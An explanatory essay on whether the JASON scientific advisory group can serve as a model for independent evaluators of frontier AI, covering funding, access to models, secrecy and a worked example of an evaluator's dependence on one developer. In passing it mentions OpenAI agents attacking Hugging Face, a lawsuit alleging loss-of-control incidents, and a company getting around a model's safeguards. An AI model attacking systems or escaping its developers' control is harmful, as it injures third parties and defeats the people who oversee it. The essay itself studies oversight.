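California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents involving a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers can ask a court to make OpenAI hand over records that no evaluator has been able to demand. But they will be looking for evidence that OpenAI broke the law, and the court may keep much of what they find confidential.

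## How far is JASON a model for independent AI evaluators?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for an AI body modeled on JASON. People have proposed organizations that share some of its features, but they have mostly looked elsewhere for precedents. JASON is still a useful comparison because its members judge secret work for the people who control access to it, much as outside evaluators do when they test an unreleased AI model.

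### What people have proposed instead

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten 2026) proposes an institute modeled on RAND, with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year. Wallsten credits RAND and its associates with the ideas that made nuclear policy workable, such as deterrence and second-strike capability (the ability to hit back after a surprise attack), and thinks AI policy has nothing comparable. The scholars would study how companies and governments behave. They would therefore not need access to unreleased models, and no one could threaten to take it away, but they also could not tell anyone whether a particular model was dangerous.

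*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments create or designate an intermediary to work inside AI companies while protecting their trade secrets. It would give regulators relevant information but keep its distance from them. It would also use secret intelligence, which the companies lack, to study what hostile states might do with AI. Its staff would have access to similar kinds of information as Jasons, but a government would decide who did the work.

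The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* differs most from JASON in how members would be chosen. It recommends a committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The UN Secretary-General would draw up a slate from open nominations, and an advisory council would approve it.

### Members, questions, findings and the freedom to leave

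An adviser's independence depends on how much control it has over its members, questions and findings, and on how free it is to leave. Private AI evaluators usually hire their own staff, much as JASON chooses its own members. But this protects evaluators less, because a developer can often find another evaluator, while DARPA had no equivalent group to turn to when it disliked JASON's membership.

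JASON's founders wanted the group to have more control over the questions it studied than it has today. According to Bialek, agencies were supposed to present a range of concerns and let the members work out their own questions from them, which later caused friction with sponsors. The plan relied on the general "need to know" that Townes had obtained.

AI evaluators need something similar. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving them the same access as the developer's own senior staff who do comparable work. A clear right to this access would make it harder for the developer to restrict it once a review had begun. METR's employees at Anthropic now have nearly this level of access, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to work from seven agreed questions.

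JASON writes its own findings, but it can't always control how sponsors describe them. In 1989 the Pentagon asked the group to review Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to ram enemy missiles with a cloud of satellites. Palladium reports that officials then released a summary saying JASON had "endorsed the concept" and announced plans to triple the program's budget to $55 billion. JASON's chairman and other members told journalists that the Pentagon was overstating their support and that countermeasures would be cheap. Their comments enraged the program's leaders, and the chairman tried to backtrack.

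The Jasons corrected the record, but they had to risk their relationship with a sponsor to do it. METR's terms with Anthropic are better in this respect, because the company can't block publication.

Finkbeiner argued that a government that wants trustworthy advice needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you". Most Jasons could afford to leave because their universities paid their salaries. The staff of an AI evaluator typically work there full-time, and they could lose their jobs if the evaluator broke with a major developer.

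Recruiting part-time academics would help, but AI has fewer experts without a stake in the outcome than physics had in 1960. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it. The paper recommends that lead auditors hold no shares in the company under review and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. These rules would not cover a professor who hopes to join the company next year.

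*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) acknowledges that political and ideological conflicts are even harder to identify. Readers of JASON's 1967 nuclear report, for example, did not know about Weinberg's ethical objections. Similarly, an evaluator's conviction that AI will kill everyone, or that such fears are silly, may affect how they interpret an ambiguous test result.

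### The customer and the seller

The most important difference is who pays. The government paid JASON to judge programs that the government itself was buying or running. An AI evaluator often depends on the company whose product it tests.

This mattered most when the sponsor was a customer. The Pentagon's research office would have gained nothing from an Army rail gun that could not fit on a tank, so it was better off learning that early. An AI developer is selling the model, so a finding that it is dangerous may delay its release, scare off customers or help someone suing the company. The developer may still want to know about the danger, but it has a strong reason to keep it from others.

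The motives of AI developers and JASON's sponsors differ less than they seem to. Developers also suffer when their models misbehave, and OpenAI had good reason to find out why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Safety staff may want an outsider's support against colleagues who are in a hurry to release a model. Some of JASON's sponsors, meanwhile, had reason to want favorable findings. NNSA needed Congress to pay for its replacement warhead, and it announced that JASON had confirmed its approach, much as a company might quote only the most favorable part of a mixed review.

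JASON and independent AI evaluators face similar pressures in an ordinary study, but their positions differ much more when they fall out with the organization that pays them. The American government has many offices with different interests. When DARPA dropped JASON in 2002, another Pentagon office took over the contract, and in 2019 NNSA and Congress stepped in. An AI developer has a single management, so if it shuts an evaluator out, no rival department can restore its access, and other developers can offer access only to their own models.

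Congress could also make an agency put a question to JASON, as it did several times about plutonium. Outsiders can rarely make an AI developer put a question to independent evaluators. *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting and was published by the think tank Third Way, says developers can walk away from voluntary testing at any time.

### Institute, non-profit or pooled fund?

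A government institute resembles JASON in that it is funded by taxpayers rather than by the company under review, but it may still lack access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's safeguards for that model, and notes that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the institute. JASON's sponsors could ignore its advice too, but they usually let it examine what they had asked about.

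An institute also answers to whichever government is in power. Wallsten notes that the United States dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute within two years. Officials may also bypass such a body. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. According to Third Way, the directive followed a report from another company rather than a systematic evaluation. The company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not been involved in the earlier tests.

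A non-profit such as METR has more of JASON's independence, since it chooses its own people and can refuse developers' money. But it has to find other donors, and relying on a single donor is risky even if that donor means well. Wallsten gives the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which depends heavily on one philanthropic funder.

A pooled fund would collect money from several developers, and perhaps from governments, and pay evaluators without letting any one contributor choose them. Congress tried something slightly similar for JASON in 2020, when it authorized $3 million for the group's overhead, according to FAS. Losing one sponsor does less damage if public money covers the offices and security staff.

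Developers that jointly controlled such a fund might still prefer gentle evaluators. Wallsten argues that industry-funded bodies drift toward consensus, and he favors money that donors cannot take back. Meta set up an irrevocable trust of $280 million for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Wallsten's own institute would need an endowment of about that size, since a $12 million budget would require $300 million at a payout of 4 percent a year.

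| | Who can cut off the money? | Who can cut off access? | Who chooses the people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON | Each sponsor, and the office that holds the shared contract | The sponsor | JASON |
| Government institute | The government | The developer, unless the law requires access | The government |
| Non-profit with grants | Its donors | The developer, unless the law requires access | The non-profit |
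| Non-profit paid from a pooled fund | The contributors together, or nobody if the money is irrevocable | The developer, unless the law requires access | The non-profit |

A pooled fund comes closest to giving an evaluator JASON's range of sponsors, but it does not give the evaluator access to the models. The nearest equivalent to JASON would be a non-profit that chose its own members and took questions from several public bodies with a legal right to examine the models. The European Commission could provide part of this under its power to appoint outside experts, but it would choose the experts itself.

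Such a group would not have to run every test. Zelikow and colleagues thought public institutes might waste money by repeating companies' expensive evaluations, but said the institutes must at least be able to judge the quality of the companies' work. JASON did this with the weapons laboratories' plutonium estimates in 2006. Hecker's later complaint about that review would apply here too, because a reviewer who starts from the developer's tests may miss a question the developer left out.

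### Trade secrets and state secrets

Jasons with the right clearances can argue about secret work with one another for weeks, but an evaluator who signs a developer's confidentiality agreement may have hardly anyone to talk to about it. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on METR's work for its *Frontier Risk Report*, describes months in which only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had shared. Once the redactions were finished and the group could consult more widely, its peers raised many considerations it had not thought of.

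Outsiders can also demand the release of government documents under the Freedom of Information Act, though they may wait a long time. The Pentagon took 35 years to release the report on nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The Act does not cover a private company's files. But many of a developer's secrets lose their commercial value when its rivals catch up, whereas a warhead design stays dangerous for decades. An evaluator could therefore ask a developer to agree in advance to release most of the evidence after a year or two.

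Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, would go much further. He told Axios, for its *First look* (2026), that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outside groups could check their work. If companies did this, the public would need a privileged group like JASON much less. Developers would answer, as McCandlish did about METR's study, that the details could help their rivals. Some test results might also help a criminal make a weapon. Neither objection would justify hiding whether a company's safety measures work.

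JASON's sponsors wanted private advice, which suited an official deciding whether to buy a weapon. But if an evaluator advises an AI developer only in private, customers and regulators have to rely on the developer to act on the advice. Customers and regulators need at least a public verdict, which an evaluator can often give without revealing secrets. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that regulators accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass a review by withholding information. JASON publicly reached much the same finding about the replacement warhead in 2007.

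### A summer is too long

Plutonium ages slowly enough for JASON to have revisited the subject in 2019 and 2026 without missing much, but developers replace AI models within months. If a company releases a major model every four months, a group that meets once a year can examine at most one in three before release, and only if the company's schedule fits the university calendar.

Full-time evaluators are therefore better placed to test new models. A summer group could take on questions that outlast any one model, such as whether a model's written reasoning reliably predicts what it will do. JASON's members spend much of their six weeks arguing, which helps with a problem like that but much less when a release is ten days away.

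### When a developer wants a different reviewer

Suppose an evaluator has 40 employees and an income of $10 million a year. One developer provides 45 percent of that income and also gives the evaluator access to the models it tests. The developer asks the evaluator to replace a reviewer who has been writing critical reports, and hints that it may end the relationship if the evaluator refuses.

The evaluator is already too dependent by almost any standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a client's share of revenue "material" when it could reasonably seem to threaten the auditor's independence, but doesn't settle on a percentage for AI. The international ethics code for accountants is stricter, requiring extra safeguards when one publicly listed client provides more than 15 percent of a firm's fees for two years in a row.

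The cost of refusing depends on more than the developer's own payments. Let *a* be the share of income that comes from the developer, and *b* the share of the remaining income that depends on access to its models. The evaluator then stands to lose

loss = *a* + *b* × (1 − *a*)

In 2002, DARPA provided nearly half of JASON's money, so *a* was a little under 0.5. The rest came through DARPA's contract, so *b* was 1 and JASON faced the worst case, losing everything. For the AI evaluator, *a* is 0.45. If 40 percent of its other income comes from foundations and insurers that want to know about this developer's models, *b* is 0.4 and the evaluator loses 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55, or 67 percent of its income. With the remaining $3.3 million, it could keep only about 13 of its 40 employees. If it had $5 million in savings, it could keep everyone for about nine months while it looked for new income.

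Two arrangements would reduce what an evaluator loses by refusing a developer. A law or contract could guarantee the evaluator access for a fixed term, even if the developer stopped paying. The developer and four other companies could also pay equal shares into a pool. If the developer then withdrew, the evaluator would lose a fifth of the 45 percent of its income that comes from the pool, or 9 percent of its total income.

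| Arrangement | Income lost in a year | How long $5 million would cover the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $6.7 million | 9 months |
| Guaranteed access only | $4.5 million | 13 months |
| Pooled payment only | $3.1 million | 19 months |
| Both | $0.9 million | About five and a half years |

The figures are invented, but they show why the evaluator needs both a pool and guaranteed access. A pool alone would keep most of the staff employed, but they could no longer test the models they knew best. If the evaluator had only guaranteed access, they could keep testing until the savings ran out.

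The evaluator could also ask for a notice period like the 180 days Congress gave JASON. Six months' notice would be worth $3.35 million in the worst case in the table, and would give the evaluator time to finish any study in progress.

Giving in would also harm the evaluator, though the harm doesn't appear in its accounts. The other reviewers would learn what happens to people who write critical reports, and some would write milder ones without being asked. If the request became public, foundations and insurers might stop trusting the evaluator's findings, and it could lose some of the income it had tried to protect.

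The developer might also have a fair complaint, for example that the reviewer leaked a document or owns shares in a rival. The contract could let the developer take this to an outside arbiter, who would decide whether the reviewer had broken a written rule. If so, the evaluator would choose the replacement. In 2002, JASON had explicit standards for its members, so it could refuse DARPA's candidates for reasons other than DARPA having proposed them.

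JASON's example supports refusing a sponsor's request less strongly than it first appears, because the Jasons had other salaries and a new sponsor appeared within months. An evaluator's forty full-time employees would be taking a bigger risk if they depended on their salaries, and no other office could give them the same models to test. An evaluator that wants to be able to refuse has to arrange funding and access to models before it gets such a request.

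### The case against copying JASON

An AI group that recruited through its members' acquaintances, as JASON does, would probably draw on the same few universities and former employers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys that found auditing already concentrated in wealthy settings, and people from poorer countries consistently underrepresented among those who assess AI's effects on society. An English-speaking group in California might not notice, for example, that a model gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa.

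Open nominations, which the Oxford proposal recommends, would widen the circle, and the group could still make the final choice itself.

Critics could also object that nobody holds JASON to account. Sponsors can stop paying, but they can do that over unwelcome advice as easily as over bad advice. Wallsten proposes a better check for his own institute: reviews by people with no stake in its survival, and a commitment to change or abandon the design if it hasn't demonstrably informed any decision within five years. A group that tests models would need a different standard, such as how often it missed dangers that later became obvious.

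Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer, because American AI policy has already become more secretive. In summer 2026, the White House prepared a framework that gives the government early access to advanced models, but decided not to publish it. Only the participating companies can see the details, according to The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute told the outlet that the public would not know whether companies were building or testing harmful capabilities. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute was also skeptical, asking "What could go wrong?" in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The government's defenders cite national security and say that the framework is still changing.

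A cleared group working within this system might need permission from both the government and the developer before publishing anything. It might still prevent some disasters, since officials can act on a private warning. But the developer could meanwhile reassure the public that eminent independent scientists had examined its models, much as Foster reassured senators about the Pentagon in 1969. An evaluator can make this harder by insisting on the right to publish the questions the developer agreed to and a list of what it refused to show, even if the findings must stay secret.
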